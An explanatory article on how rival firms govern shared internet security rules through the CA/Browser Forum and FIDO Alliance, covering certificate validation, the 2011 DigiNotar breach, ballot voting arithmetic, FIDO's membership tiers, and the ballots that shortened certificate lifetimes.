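# How rival firms set shared security rules: the CA/Browser Forum and the FIDO Alliance

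## What the two consortia do and why rivals need them

The CA/Browser Forum and the FIDO Alliance are industry bodies in which competing firms agree on security rules for the internet. The Forum brings together certificate authorities (CAs), which issue the digital certificates that browsers use to check a website's identity, and "certificate consumers", its term for the makers of browsers and other software that relies on those certificates. Its best-known work is the Baseline Requirements, the minimum rules for issuing certificates. The FIDO (Fast IDentity Online) Alliance wrote the login standard behind passkeys, which let people sign in with a fingerprint, a PIN or a security key instead of a password.

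The CA/Browser Forum and the FIDO Alliance are groups that include rival firms, and neither is a regulator. The Forum's *Bylaws* describe it as a voluntary gathering with no corporate status and no "regulatory or industry powers over its members or others". The FIDO Alliance is a private consortium that invites any company to join. No statute requires the members of either group to agree. They do so because each group faces a security problem that no single firm can fix.

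### What a certificate does

When someone opens a bank's website, the traffic crosses networks that the bank does not run, and whoever controls one of those networks can try to answer in the bank's place. Encryption alone does not prevent this, because the browser could set up an encrypted connection with an impostor. The browser also needs evidence of who is at the other end. The protocol for this is Transport Layer Security (TLS), the "s" in "https". *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2026) always requires the server to prove its identity but makes proof from the user optional. The server's proof takes five steps, three of which happen long before the user visits the site.

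1. The site's operator makes a key pair, which is two mathematically related numbers. The private key stays on the site's server and the public key can go to anyone. Anybody with the public key can check a signature made with the private key, but cannot in practice work out the private key from it.
2. The operator asks a CA for a certificate. The CA must first check that the applicant controls the domain name in question. In one method, which Google's *How the Chrome Root Program Keeps Users Safe* (2023) describes, the CA picks a random value for the applicant to place on the website and then looks for it there.
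3. The CA writes a file that ties the domain name to the site's public key, and signs the file with a private key of its own. This signed file is the certificate.
4. When a browser connects, the server sends the certificate together with a fresh signature. Certificates are public and anyone can copy one, so the signature is there to prove that the server holds the matching private key, as the software documentation in siotls' *Certificate Verify* explains.
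5. The browser checks that the certificate is for the right domain and is still in date, that the signatures are good, and that the CA is one it has on its list. For a CA that is missing from the list, TLS has an error of its own, "unknown CA", and the user typically gets a warning page instead of the site.

The whole process depends on the list in the last step, which engineers call the root store. The rules and staff behind it are called a root program. Google builds Chrome on the open-source project Chromium. According to Chromium's *Frequently Asked Questions*, Google adds CAs to Chrome's root store and removes them "at its sole discretion", normally about four times a year, and a change typically reaches running browsers within 24 hours. Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla keep their own lists. Most people never look at these lists, so in effect a handful of software makers decide which CAs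 the public trusts to vouch for identity.

The Forum's rules also get their force this way. The Forum has no power to punish a CA, but Google's policy for CAs incorporates the Baseline Requirements and adds further demands, so a CA that ignores the Forum's rules risks its place in Chrome.

### Why one careless CA endangers every site

By default, any public CA may issue certificates for any domain name if it validates control of the domain, according to *Certificate Authority Authorization (CAA)* from Let's Encrypt, which is itself a CA. A browser will therefore accept a certificate for a bank's domain from any CA on its list, including CAs the bank has never dealt with, so the bank may gain less than one would expect from choosing its own CA carefully. A fault in one CA's checks could affect every domain on the web.

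The standard example is DigiNotar, a Dutch CA that began in 1998 as a collaboration of notaries and issued certificates for ordinary websites and for the Dutch government. An intruder broke into it in the summer of 2011. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), the report of the investigation by the security firm Fox-IT, reconstructed the events from about 400 disk images. The intruder got into DigiNotar's public web servers on 17 June, reached the part of the network that held the CA servers on 1 July, and issued the first false certificate on 10 July. The intruder eventually controlled all eight servers that ran DigiNotar's CAs.

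Those servers stood in a highly secured room, but Fox-IT's interim report, *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach* (Prins, 2011), found that a single user name and password opened all of them. The password was weak enough to guess by brute force. The public web servers ran outdated software, and none of the servers the investigators examined had antivirus protection.

The investigators counted at least 531 false certificates. The names on them included Google, Facebook, Skype, Twitter and the CIA, as well as several of DigiNotar's competitors, such as VeriSign and Thawte. DigiNotar's staff found the first of them on 19 July, after repairing a routine test that had stopped working. They revoked the ones they knew of, and by the end of July they believed they had contained the damage. They did not promptly tell customers or the authorities. *Operation Black Tulip*, by the EU's cybersecurity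 agency ENISA, lists this failure first among its complaints.

They had missed a certificate that covered every address under google.com. From 4 August somebody used it on a massive scale to pose as Google, most likely by feeding false entries into the system that translates domain names into network addresses. Browsers ask a CA whether a certificate is still good, and DigiNotar logged such requests for this one from 298,140 network addresses, 95% of them in Iran. Hoogstraaten and colleagues warn that this is a very rough guide to the number of people, because users can share an address or use several. The attacker could probably read the victims' email and use it to reset their passwords at other services.

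It came to light partly by luck. Chrome had an extra check for certificates on Google's own sites, and on 28 August a Gmail user posted Chrome's warning on a Google help forum. Users of a site without such a check would have seen no warning. DigiNotar revoked the certificate on 29 August. The Dutch government withdrew its trust on 3 September, and Microsoft, Mozilla and Google removed DigiNotar's root certificates from all their products, as SecurityWeek reported. This removal, called distrust, is the heaviest penalty a CA can face. A court declared DigiNotar bankrupt on 20 September.

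The intruder did not have to break into Google. Google's users in Iran were exposed by poor password and patching practices at a Dutch firm that most of them had presumably never heard of. Some partial remedies now exist. A site owner can publish a record that names the CAs allowed to issue for its domain, but this relies on each CA to look up the record and obey it, so it guards better against an honest CA's mistake than against an intruder who controls a CA's systems. Chromium's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.6* allows Google to restrict a CA to certain domains. Chrome also consults public logs of certificates. By default, though, any listed CA can still issue for any domain, and Google still describes the system as only as safe as its weakest link.

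Rival CAs need common rules because a CA that spends heavily on security cannot protect its customers from a competitor that does not, and it has higher costs than that competitor. If one browser maker alone refuses a widely used CA, many sites stop working in its browser but still work in others, and users may blame the browser. A minimum standard that binds all CAs and has the backing of all the large browsers eases both problems.

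### Why no firm could replace the password alone

A certificate lets users check which site they are connected to, but it doesn't identify them to the site. Most sites have relied on passwords for that. Passwords are vulnerable because users have to hand them over to prove they know them. In phishing, a fraudster puts up a copy of a login page and collects what people type. Certificates give little protection against this because the fraudster can get a valid one for a lookalike domain that he controls.

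People also reuse passwords. In an early overview of its work, the FIDO Alliance (2013) cited an older Microsoft estimate that the average user had 25 accounts and 6.5 passwords. The figures are old, but they show why a stolen database does so much harm. A site has to store something to check passwords against, and a thief who steals it and recovers the passwords can try them on the same people's other accounts. A careless website can therefore harm a careful one, much as DigiNotar could harm a careful CA's customers. When the FIDO Alliance announced its formation in *Lenovo, Nok Nok Labs, PayPal, and Validity Lead an Open Industry Alliance* (2013), it blamed reuse, malware and phishing, and conceded that repeated attempts to change users' habits had failed.

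Better login methods existed in 2013. Lenovo had been shipping laptops with fingerprint readers for nearly a decade. But a fingerprint reader can log someone in to a website only if the website can accept the result, and no website was going to write separate code for every make of laptop. A website could instead hand out its own security devices, but these cost money to replace, and customers would have to carry them alongside other websites' devices.

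Buying a system from a specialist was not much more attractive. The alliance estimated that more than 100 vendors had proprietary login systems, with about a dozen new vendors each year. Each system needed its own integration work, which could cost well over a million dollars if the system was complex, and a customer who picked the wrong vendor had to pay again for the next. Few relying parties (the websites and apps that users log in to) would take that risk. The alliance was recruiting members at the time and gave no source for its vendor estimate, but the argument would hold even if the true figures were half as large. Websites waited for a method that most of their users' devices would support, and device makers had little reason to build in a method that websites did not accept.

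### How the two bodies began

The CA/Browser Forum (2013) dates its start to 2005, when CAs and browser makers set out to give users more assurance about the websites they visit. It issued its first rules, version 1.0 of the Extended Validation Guidelines, in June 2007. These covered one kind of certificate, for which the CA takes extra steps to verify the organisation behind a domain. Browsers at the time marked sites that had these certificates with a change of colour or an icon.

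Ordinary certificates had no shared rules until the Forum adopted the first Baseline Requirements in 2011. CAs and browser makers had by then been meeting for about six years, even though ordinary certificates were the ones a careless CA could most easily get wrong. The Forum says it wanted to improve the schemes by which CAs get into software makers' lists, and to extend common standards beyond extended validation to all other website certificates. It does not present the rules as a response to the collapse of DigiNotar in the same year. CAs and browser makers have kept amending the rules since, most recently in September 2026.

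FIDO began in late 2009 with a sales conversation between Michael Barrett, PayPal's head of information security, and a fingerprint-sensor executive named Kesanupalli. Barrett said he would want a standard that several vendors could meet. According to the FIDO Alliance's own history, Kesanupalli then went to rival sensor companies and large device distributors. Those talks led to the basic design, in which the fingerprint never leaves the device and only unlocks a cryptographic key there.

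Six companies founded the alliance in July 2012 and launched it publicly on 12 February 2013. PayPal needed to log people in, Lenovo made computers, Infineon made chips, Validity Sensors made fingerprint sensors, Agnitio sold voice recognition and Nok Nok Labs sold the server software. They were mostly potential suppliers and customers of one another, and had less to compete over than CAs do. Larger firms, some of them direct competitors, joined soon afterwards. By October 2013 the alliance had more than 50 members, with Google, BlackBerry and MasterCard on its board (FIDO Alliance, 2013).

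### A minimum rule and a new standard

The Forum sets minimum standards for firms that are already in a market. CAs sold certificates before it existed and would go on selling them without it. Its members argue about how much checking every CA must do and how soon CAs that fall short must meet the standard. Even a CA that dislikes the outcome has strong reason to comply, because its certificates are worth very little to a website if the main browsers reject them.

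FIDO had nothing similar to rely on. It had to create a new product and then persuade makers of chips, sensors, phones, laptops and browsers, as well as websites, to adopt it at about the same time. A website that kept using passwords lost nothing, at least at first. The FIDO Alliance (2015) listed adoption programmes among its aims, alongside writing specifications and formal standardisation. This makes sense because its main risk was that nobody would use its specifications, whereas the Forum's is that a member will falsely claim to follow its rules.

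The distinction matters for anyone who wants to borrow from either body. The companies that build the most capable AI models have had a joint organisation since 2023, the Frontier Model Forum, and some of the security practices they might agree on are minimum rules for work they already do, while others would be new tools that somebody has to design and others have to adopt. Between them, the two older bodies have had to:

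1. decide who votes and how to count the votes;
2. pass rules that some members oppose;
3. find out who breaks the rules, and make it cost them something;
4. settle on one technical standard where members arrive with several;
5. get websites and ordinary users to adopt it;
6. share the cost, including with firms that would rather let others pay;
7. do all this without breaking competition law.

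## Deciding who votes and how votes are counted

The CA/Browser Forum counts the votes of CAs and browser makers separately, and a rule needs support in both groups, because CAs far outnumber browser makers. In a single count, CAs, which have to follow the rules, could always outvote browser makers, which rely on those rules, and browser makers would have little reason to keep attending. The FIDO Alliance instead has several levels of membership, and only members at the top level vote on the final text of a standard.

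### How a proposal becomes a rule

The Forum has two classes of voter, certificate issuers and certificate consumers. An issuer must run a CA that has passed a recognised audit and that actively issues certificates, as the CA/Browser Forum explains in its membership criteria. Each organisation has one vote whatever its size, its affiliates have none, and a firm that qualifies for both classes has to pick one. Most technical votes take place in a specialised working group, such as the one for website certificates, and the Forum as a whole does not have to approve the outcome. The working groups follow the procedure in the bylaws of the CA/Browser Forum:

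1. A member drafts a ballot and finds endorsers from two other voting members.
2. Members discuss it for at least seven days. Each new version restarts the seven days, and the ballot lapses if 90 days pass after the latest version without a vote.
3. Members vote for exactly seven days, by email to a list that anyone can read.
4. The chair announces the result within three business days.
5. If the ballot passes and it changes the Forum's guidelines, members get time to check the text against their patents. They have 30 days for an amendment and 60 for a new guideline. If nobody files a patent notice, the rule becomes final when the period ends.

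An amendment therefore takes at least 7 + 7 + 30 = 44 days, and a new guideline at least 74. Both figures assume that the chair announces the result and opens the patent review on the day voting closes. The chair may take three business days for each of those steps, which adds a little over a week. A ballot on the Forum's own affairs, such as a change to the bylaws, needs no patent review and can pass in 14 days.

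Real ballots can take close to the minimum time. In 2026, the CA/Browser Forum adopted three amendments to its rules for email certificates 44, 46 and 48 days after the dates at the top of their pages, although it does not explain what those dates mark. The 44 days cover only the formal stage. The proposer has to draft the text and win support beforehand, and a ballot can give CAs a later compliance deadline.

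The requirement to vote on the public list is strict. The SSL Store's *CAB Forum Voting* describes a 2017 dispute over a ballot on which Microsoft's vote was decisive. The Microsoft employee who sent the vote was not on the mailing list, so the list rejected his email, and Ryan Sleevi of Google argued that the vote could not count. The current bylaws make each member responsible for getting its vote to the right list, and a vote that does not reach it is void, with no appeal.

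### The test for passing

A ballot has to meet four conditions:

- at least two thirds of the issuers' votes are in favour;
- at least "50% plus one" of the consumers' votes are in favour;
- at least one member of each class votes yes;
- more than half of the active voting members take part.

The two fractions are nearly as old as the Forum's rules. The CA/Browser Forum (2007) put them to its members in December of that year, and they also appear in the CA/Browser Forum (2017) wording, which still called the two classes "CAs" and "browsers". Much else has changed, and the Forum's *Bylaws History* lists 16 numbered versions between 2012 and 2023.

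The number of active members is the average number of voting organisations that took part in the last three Forum meetings and teleconferences, so a member that never attends does not make the quorum harder to reach. Dimitris Zacharopoulos of HARICA, a Greek CA, drafted wording to limit the count to members with a vote, noting that non-voting participants could otherwise affect the quorum (Zacharopoulos, 2020). In *Vote Results on Ballot FORUM-022*, Zacharopoulos (2024) put half of the active membership at 14, which made the quorum 15.

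An abstention counts towards the quorum but is left out of both fractions, as the CA/Browser Forum (2019) noted when it announced a result. A member that abstains therefore helps to make the vote valid but leaves the decision to others. A ballot could pass with one yes vote from an issuer and one from a consumer if every other member abstained.

The quorum can also make a "no" vote backfire. Suppose there are 30 active members, so 16 must take part, and 15 have voted yes. If the only opponent stays silent, the ballot fails for lack of a quorum. If that opponent is an issuer and votes no, its vote completes the quorum and the ballot passes.

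"50% plus one" is less clear than it looks. In the CA/Browser Forum's *Voting process clarification*, a participant asked whether one browser's yes would be enough if two other browsers abstained. Half of one vote, plus one, is 1.5 votes, which a single voter can never reach. The two possible readings give the same answer for an even number of votes and different answers for an odd number:

| Consumer votes cast | Yes votes needed if the rule means "more than half" | Yes votes needed if it means half, plus one whole vote |
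|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 (impossible) |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 4 |

The Forum appears to follow the first reading. In June 2026 Mozilla was the only consumer to vote on a ballot, and Zacharopoulos (2026) recorded the requirement as met in *Initial Vote Results on Ballot SC087v2*. The CA/Browser Forum (2018) had also written "greater than 50%" for the browsers' share. Still, the bylaws keep the awkward wording, and the result of a close vote among three or five browser makers could depend on how it is read.

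### A vote with 30 issuers and 4 consumers

Suppose that 30 issuers and 4 consumers vote, with no abstentions. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC083v3* (2025) had the same turnout.

The ballot needs yes votes from two thirds of the 30 issuers, which is 20, and from more than half of the 4 consumers, which is 3. Eleven issuers can therefore block it, because the remaining 19 are only 63% of issuers. Two consumers can also block it, even if all 32 other voters support it.

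Blocking a rule takes 11 issuers or two consumers, which is about 32% or 6% of all 34 voters. These percentages somewhat overstate the consumers' advantage, because two consumers are half of their class, while 11 issuers are just over a third of theirs. Issuers therefore need a smaller share of their own class to block a rule, but consumers need only two companies to agree.

Abstentions change these numbers. If 6 of the 30 issuers abstain, the ballot needs 16 of the remaining 24, and 9 can block it. If two of the four consumers abstain, the other two must both vote yes, so either can block the ballot. In June 2026, Mozilla was the only consumer to vote, so the outcome depended on its vote.

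### Who gains from this design and who has no vote

The design mainly protects each class from the other. All 30 issuers together cannot loosen the Baseline Requirements unless most of the voting consumers agree, and the browser makers cannot add a new duty if more than a third of the CAs object. The public list of how each firm voted also helps, because a CA that opposes a security rule has to consider how its vote looks to the root programs.

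Izenpe, a small CA from the Basque Country, formally has the same vote as DigiCert, one of the largest CAs in the world. Consumers also have equal votes. The CA/Browser Forum's *Members* lists 13 of them, including little-known firms such as QikFox and Zertificon alongside Apple and Google. Under the rules, the two blocking consumers in the arithmetic above could have few users. This problem did not arise in the 2025 ballot, where the four consumers who voted were Apple, Cisco, Google and Mozilla.

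The power to block a rule protects CAs less than it appears to, because Google decides the policy of its own root program and already adds requirements to the Forum's. If eleven CAs keep a rule out of the Baseline Requirements, Google can still put it in Chrome's policy. CAs know this when they vote, which presumably makes them more willing to compromise.

Website owners and ordinary users have no vote, although website owners must install and renew certificates under the resulting rules. Anyone who signs the patent agreement can, however, become an "interested party", join working groups and write to the public list. Interested parties include the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group; Cloudflare, a company that runs infrastructure for many websites; and several private individuals. "Associate members", such as the European standards body ETSI, can attend meetings. Neither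 interested parties nor associate members can vote, and the voting members may remove an interested party at their discretion.

This indirect representation can reasonably be defended. Browser makers compete for users and have some interest in keeping them safe, CAs have to keep website owners as customers, and it is hard to say who could vote for millions of websites. But indirect representation works best where interests match. A browser maker gains from a stricter rule without paying the website's staff to carry it out. CAs do hear from website owners, but because they also sell them certificates, their interests are not always the same.

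### How FIDO decides

FIDO has four levels of membership. The FIDO Alliance publishes a table of their rights, and the membership agreement in the FIDO Alliance (2023) copy, in force since January 2020, gives the details:

| Level | Votes in working groups | Votes on the board | May chair a working group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sponsor | Yes | No | No |
| Government | No | No | No |
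| Associate | No, and takes part only by invitation | No | No |

Only FIDO's board can approve a specification. It also creates the working groups, appoints their chairs and accepts or rejects applicants for membership. The board has no limit on seats, and each board-level company names one delegate. A sponsor can apply for a seat after at least six months of active work in FIDO's groups.

Companies that run websites and apps have a direct say in FIDO's login standard, which they lack in the Forum's rules for certificates. The FIDO Alliance lists PayPal, Visa, TikTok and OpenAI among its board-level members, along with Microsoft and Samsung. Ordinary users have no seat in either body.

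Members below board level have few formal protections. Under the FIDO Alliance (2014) bylaws, the corporation has no members as California's non-profit law defines the term, so a company's rights come from its contract with FIDO. The board can change that contract by its own vote, and a member that dislikes the change can leave within 30 days.

Where the agreement does not require a vote, FIDO tries to reach consensus first and votes only if consensus takes too long. A specification must pass three votes, according to the FIDO Alliance's *FIDO IPR flowchart v4.1 W3C* (2020). A simple majority of the working group accepts a first text as its working draft. A "supermajority" of the group then sends the draft to all members for review. Finally, the board approves it by a "full supermajority".

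The FIDO Alliance (2015) defined a supermajority as 66% of those voting and a full supermajority as 66% of everyone entitled to vote. If 30 of a board's 40 qualified delegates vote, a supermajority needs 20 votes and a full supermajority needs 27. Fourteen delegates can therefore block a specification by staying away, whereas in the Forum absent members affect only the quorum. FIDO limits the effect of absences by requiring delegates to meet participation rules before they count as qualified.

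Under the written rules, FIDO's process is also slower than the Forum's. After the working group releases a review draft, members have 90 days to exclude patents, and the board then has up to 45 days to vote on the group's recommendation. The patent period alone is about twice as long as the Forum's minimum for a complete amendment.

Many companies in FIDO have no final vote, and they probably accept this because losing a decision hurts them less than it would in the CA/Browser Forum. Under the 2015 agreement, no member has to use a specification that FIDO approves, and each may build a competing product. A sponsor that dislikes a specification can ignore it, at least until its customers start asking for it. A CA that dislikes a new Baseline Requirement has to follow it anyway if it wants browsers to accept its certificates. The Forum has more need to give each CA a vote because its decisions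 bind them all.

FIDO also controls only part of the standard. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which publishes many of the web's core standards, publishes WebAuthn, the part that lets a website ask a browser to create or use a passkey. FIDO writes the specification for how a computer or phone talks to a separate device such as a security key. Under the W3C's process document, a group has consensus when a substantial number of its participants support a decision and no participant registers a formal objection. One participant can therefore force the W3C to deal with a complaint that FIDO's board could have outvoted. This gives browser makers and others a second chance to object to the part of the standard that affects every website.

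FIDO and the W3C have some overlap in leadership. Dr. Moriyama, a member of FIDO's leadership, is also on the W3C's board of directors, according to the FIDO Alliance. Large companies are prominent too. The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Leadership* lists Sam Srinivas, a Google product manager, as the alliance's president.

### What research on committees suggests

Consensus is often criticized as slow. The economist Timothy Simcoe tested this in *Standard Setting Committees* (2012), using data from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). The IETF writes many of the internet's standards and works by "rough consensus" without formal votes. Its production of standards slowed between 1993 and 2003, while the internet was becoming commercial.

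Simcoe's explanation for the slowdown was that companies had more money at stake in the details, so they held out longer for the version that suited them. To test this, he compared proposals for official standards, which companies had reason to fight over, with documents that passed through the same organisation but were not endorsed as standards. If the IETF had merely become busier or the technology harder, both kinds should have slowed similarly. Simcoe found that greater commercial participation was associated with longer delays for the standards in particular, and he linked the slowdown to conflict over who would gain.

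This is good evidence that commercial rivalry can slow a consensus body, but it does not show that voting would have been faster overall. The IETF wrote technical standards that let products work together, so it resembles FIDO and the W3C more than it resembles the Forum, although the Forum's members also have plenty to fight over. Because the voting week is fixed, a minority of fewer than 11 issuers in the example above cannot delay a ballot just by continuing to argue. A larger minority can defeat the ballot, and the proposer then has to start again. Much of the delay that Simcoe measured could move to the months before a ballot, which the 44-day calendar does not include.

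Delay may also have some value. Joseph Farrell and Simcoe, in *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (2012), modelled a committee as a contest in which each side waits for the other to give up. The side with the better proposal has more reason to wait, so the contest tends to select better technology, though it takes longer. In their model, a neutral party who can break a deadlock may improve the outcome, even without knowing which proposal is better. Neither the Forum nor FIDO has such a party. The Forum's chair comes from a member company and has no casting vote, and FIDO's executive director presides over the board, but only delegates vote.

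None of this research settles whether a body is legitimate or treats small members fairly. On those points, the Forum's equal votes seem better than FIDO's membership levels for rules that members cannot refuse. FIDO's levels make more sense for a voluntary product, where the companies that will have to build it need to be able to rely on one another.

In *Coordination through Committees and Markets* (1988), Farrell and Garth Saloner modeled firms that negotiate a standard and firms that each go ahead and hope others follow. Negotiation took longer but produced better results, even after allowing for the lost time. Results were better still when firms negotiated but any of them could break off and move first. This is only a model, with two firms that both want to end up with the same standard. But the Forum works in much the same way, because a browser maker that loses a ballot can still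 change the rules of its own root program.

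## Passing a contested rule: certificate lifetimes from 2017 to 2029

Every certificate has an expiry date, and the Baseline Requirements limit how far ahead a CA may set it. The first version of the rules allowed 60 months. From March 2029 the limit will be 47 days. Most of the argument in between took place over four ballots:

| Ballot | Vote | Limit proposed | Issuers: yes / no / abstain | Consumers: yes / no / abstain | Result |
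|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 185 | February 2017 | 398 days | 1 / 24 / 3 | 2 / 2 / 1 | Failed |
| 193 | March 2017 | 825 days | 24 / 0 / 3 | 5 / 0 / 1 | Passed |
| SC22 | September 2019 | 398 days | 11 / 20 / 2 | 7 / 0 / 0 | Failed |
| SC-081v3 | April 2025 | 47 days, by 2029 | 25 / 0 / 5 | 4 / 0 / 0 | Passed |

The table omits Apple's February 2020 announcement that it would impose the 398-day limit through its own root program. The issuers had voted down that limit for the second time about five months earlier.

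### What a shorter lifetime protects against

A certificate records what a CA found on a particular day. The domain may later change hands, a thief may copy the private key, or the CA may discover that it made a mistake. Browsers keep accepting the certificate until it expires, unless the CA revokes it (declares it invalid early) and they receive notice of the revocation.

CAs may also reuse an old domain check for a new certificate, so the reuse period adds to the certificate's lifetime. Under the 2019 rules, a CA could check a domain, reuse the check 825 days later and issue a certificate valid for another 825 days. The total is 1,650 days, or about four and a half years, and the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC022v2* gives the same figure. If the domain changed owners the day after the check, the former owner could hold a valid certificate for the new owner's website for nearly all of that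 time. To exploit it, the former owner would also have to intercept the site's traffic, as the attacker did with DigiNotar's false Google certificate.

Clint Wilson of Apple opened the debate on the 47-day limit in *Discussion Period Begins* (2025), where several people tried to quantify the risk. Zane Ma, whose research Apple had cited, counted 3.6 million domains that changed owners between April 2013 and July 2021, or roughly 445,000 a year, and called this a lower bound. Dimitris Zacharopoulos of HARICA asked what share of all domains this was, because a tiny share would not justify making every site renew more often. Ma answered that the absolute number mattered more, since the Forum has treated even a single misissued certificate as a problem.

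Revocation is meant to deal with such cases, but it works badly. A CA can publish a list of revoked certificates or answer a browser's query about a particular one. Queries slow page loading, sometimes get no answer, and can reveal to the CA which sites a person visits. Davidson (2025), in *TLS Certificate Lifetimes Will Officially Reduce to 47 Days*, a post for the CA DigiCert, notes that browsers often ignore both systems. An expiry date is much more dependable because the browser can check it without contacting anyone.

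Short lifetimes also make it easier to retire a weak algorithm. If researchers find a flaw in a certificate-signing method, browsers cannot reject that method without breaking websites until the last certificate that uses it expires. Jody Cloutier (2017), in *Draft Ballot 185*, gave this as Microsoft's reason for wanting shorter lifetimes.

The benefit shrinks with each cut, however. Ma looked at certificates whose keys had been compromised and added up how long they stayed valid afterwards. A 90-day limit would have reduced this exposure by 75.2%, and a 45-day limit by 89.6%. Going from 90 to 45 days would therefore have removed more than half of the remaining exposure, but only about 14% of the original amount. Roman Fischer of the CA SwissSign doubted the underlying data, because operators may once have given "key compromise" as the reason for revocations that had other causes.

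### What it costs

Renewing a certificate by hand means requesting a new one, proving control of the domain when the CA needs a fresh check, and installing the new file on every server that uses it. The SSL Store's *Industry to Shift to 47-Day SSL/TLS Certificate Validity by 2029* estimates about one renewal a year under a 398-day limit, two at 200 days, four at 100 days and eight at 47 days. If a site misses a renewal, browsers show its visitors a full-page warning.

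Large organisations have further difficulties. Symantec (2017), then a CA, pointed out that certificates also sit in appliances and applications unrelated to browsers, and that companies plan their budgets in the last quarter of the year. Many also freeze changes to their systems at busy times. Wendy Brown, who works on the US government's certificate infrastructure, argued in Wilson's thread that a 90-day certificate is easier to schedule around a freeze than a 45-day one. Aaron Gable of Let's Encrypt was unconvinced, because servers restart and replace other credentials during a freeze anyway.

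CAs would also have to issue, record and publicly log about eight times as many certificates. HARICA thought planning for four times its current volume was more feasible.

Software can do nearly all of the site operator's work. With a protocol called ACME, a server can automatically request a certificate, prove control of its domain and install the certificate. Let's Encrypt issues 90-day certificates this way, and Zacharopoulos accepted that they had worked well for most sites for years. He also accepted that whether certificates last 100 days or 10 makes little difference to a site with sound automation. The dispute is mostly about sites without such automation, such as public agencies with old systems and small firms with no IT staff.

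### One issuer in favour, 24 against

Ryan Sleevi of Google proposed Ballot 185, and Mozilla and Let's Encrypt endorsed it. It would have cut the maximum lifetime from 39 months to 398 days for certificates issued from 24 August 2017, six months after the vote. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot 185* lists Let's Encrypt as the only issuer in favour. Google and Mozilla voted yes, Microsoft and the Chinese browser maker Qihoo 360 voted no, and Apple abstained. The ballot failed among both issuers and browser makers.

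Sleevi sorted the objections on the day of the result, in a message that Richard (2017) of the CA WoSign quoted in his reply. Of the 27 issuers that voted no or abstained:

- 13 had offered no suggestion for improving the proposal;
- 8 thought six months too little time to prepare;
- 9 thought 13 months too short a lifetime, including 5 of the 8 who also wanted more time;
- 2, HARICA and OATI, had other reasons.

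Ben Wilson (2017), in *Ballot 185 (Revised)*, explained DigiCert's vote by saying that its customers were not ready and that it would prefer two years. When Curt Spann (2017), in *Ballot 185 (Revised)*, cast Apple's abstention, he quoted a message in which GoDaddy complained that nobody had tried to build consensus.

The browser makers who held back were open to shorter lifetimes in principle. Cloutier (2017), in *Ballot 185 (Revised)*, called shortening "the right thing to do" but the proposed period unworkable. Eight days earlier he had written that Microsoft had considered making shorter lifetimes a condition of its own root program. Geoff Keating (2017), in *Ballot 185 (Revised)*, wrote that Apple expected a small net benefit but thought the costs might far outweigh it. He said Apple would probably support 27 months.

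Sleevi had also warned before the vote that if the ballot failed, the next step would be to require the change through a browser program. Robin Alden of Comodo, the CA now called Sectigo, asked whether this meant that Google would impose the limit in Chrome whatever the result. In *CFCA votes “NO” on Ballot 185*, Zhang Yi, who worked for the Chinese CA CFCA, was reminded of a king in *Game of Thrones*: "I'm the king, I get what I want". Zhang also argued that root programs had long added requirements on matters that the Baseline Requirements left open, but Google was now proposing to override a limit that the Forum had set and was about to vote on.

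Both CAs voted no despite the warning. If they expected that Google would not go ahead alone, they were right at first.

### A compromise written by the CAs

Three weeks later the Forum voted on a limit of 825 days, or about 27 months. Chris Bailey of Entrust Datacard, a CA, proposed it, and Comodo, DigiCert and GlobalSign endorsed it. All four companies had voted against Ballot 185. The limit would apply from 1 March 2018, nearly a year after the vote. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot 193* (2017) records no votes against it in either class.

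Google voted yes, although Sleevi had said after the February vote that 27 months was unacceptably long. He had also rejected a phased reduction, saying that earlier phased changes had led to confusion and incomplete preparation. Google may have preferred a modest cut to none, since the compromise shortened the old 39-month limit by roughly 30%.

Mozilla was the only browser maker to abstain. Gervase Markham (2017), in *Voting has started on Ballot 193*, did not want to oppose an improvement, but he thought it unwise to pass the rule without deciding whether 825 days was a final limit or a first step. Website operators could not plan properly without knowing this. The Forum left the question open, and Google raised it again two years later.

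### Every browser maker in favour

Sleevi proposed 398 days again in 2019, this time with Apple and Let's Encrypt as endorsers. The limit was to apply from April 2020, a month later than in his first draft, to help customers whose change freezes last through February. All seven consumers that voted were in favour: Apple, Cisco, Google, Microsoft, Mozilla, Opera and 360. Microsoft and 360 had voted no in 2017.

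He wrote that the ballot was needed because CAs routinely issued certificates that had never met the rules, and some past and present members had backdated certificates to get around a deadline. He also thought that long lifetimes caused outages, because people forget how or when to replace a certificate they last handled two years ago.

Eleven issuers voted yes and 20 voted no. The ballot needed 21 of those 31 votes, so it failed by ten. (The Forum's notice says that the issuers' requirement "was met", which must be a mistake, since the same notice announces that the ballot failed.) But the issuers were no longer almost unanimous in their opposition. Buypass, SHECA and Sectigo had voted no in 2017 and now voted yes.

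### Apple's own rule

Apple announced at the Forum's February 2020 meeting that its products would reject any website certificate issued on or after 1 September 2020 with a lifetime over 398 days. Entrust's *Apple announces 398 day maximum certificate lifetime* (2020) warned customers that Apple might also distrust a CA that issued such a certificate. Sectigo's *Apple to Limit Accepted TLS Certificate Duration to One Year* explained that certificates issued before September could still last up to 825 days.

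No CA had to agree to this. A website normally uses the same certificate for all its visitors, and few websites are willing to turn away everyone with an iPhone. The strictest of the large browsers therefore sets the limit for the whole market. Google and Mozilla soon adopted the same limit for Chrome and Firefox, and that summer the Forum passed a ballot aligning its own rules with the browsers' policies. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *TLS Certificates Now Have 398 Day Lifespans* (2020), the limit covered all publicly trusted website certificates from September.

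Apple had not voted for this limit in 2017. Google had threatened to impose it but waited, probably in part because users might have blamed Chrome if it had been the only browser to reject a site. By 2020 every large browser maker had publicly voted for 398 days in ballot SC22. The ballot failed, but Apple could now be fairly confident that none of them would try to benefit from accepting longer-lived certificates.

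A CA that votes no is normally voting to keep the existing rule. But if Apple will impose its own rule on its own when a ballot fails, the CA is choosing between the ballot and Apple's rule. It should then vote for any ballot it prefers to Apple's rule, even if it likes the existing rule better than both, so a unanimous vote is weaker evidence that members like the new rule.

The dates roughly show how long the issuers could delay a rule by blocking it. Ballot 185 would have introduced the 398-day limit in August 2017, but the limit took effect in September 2020, about three years later. Their second refusal delayed it by five months.

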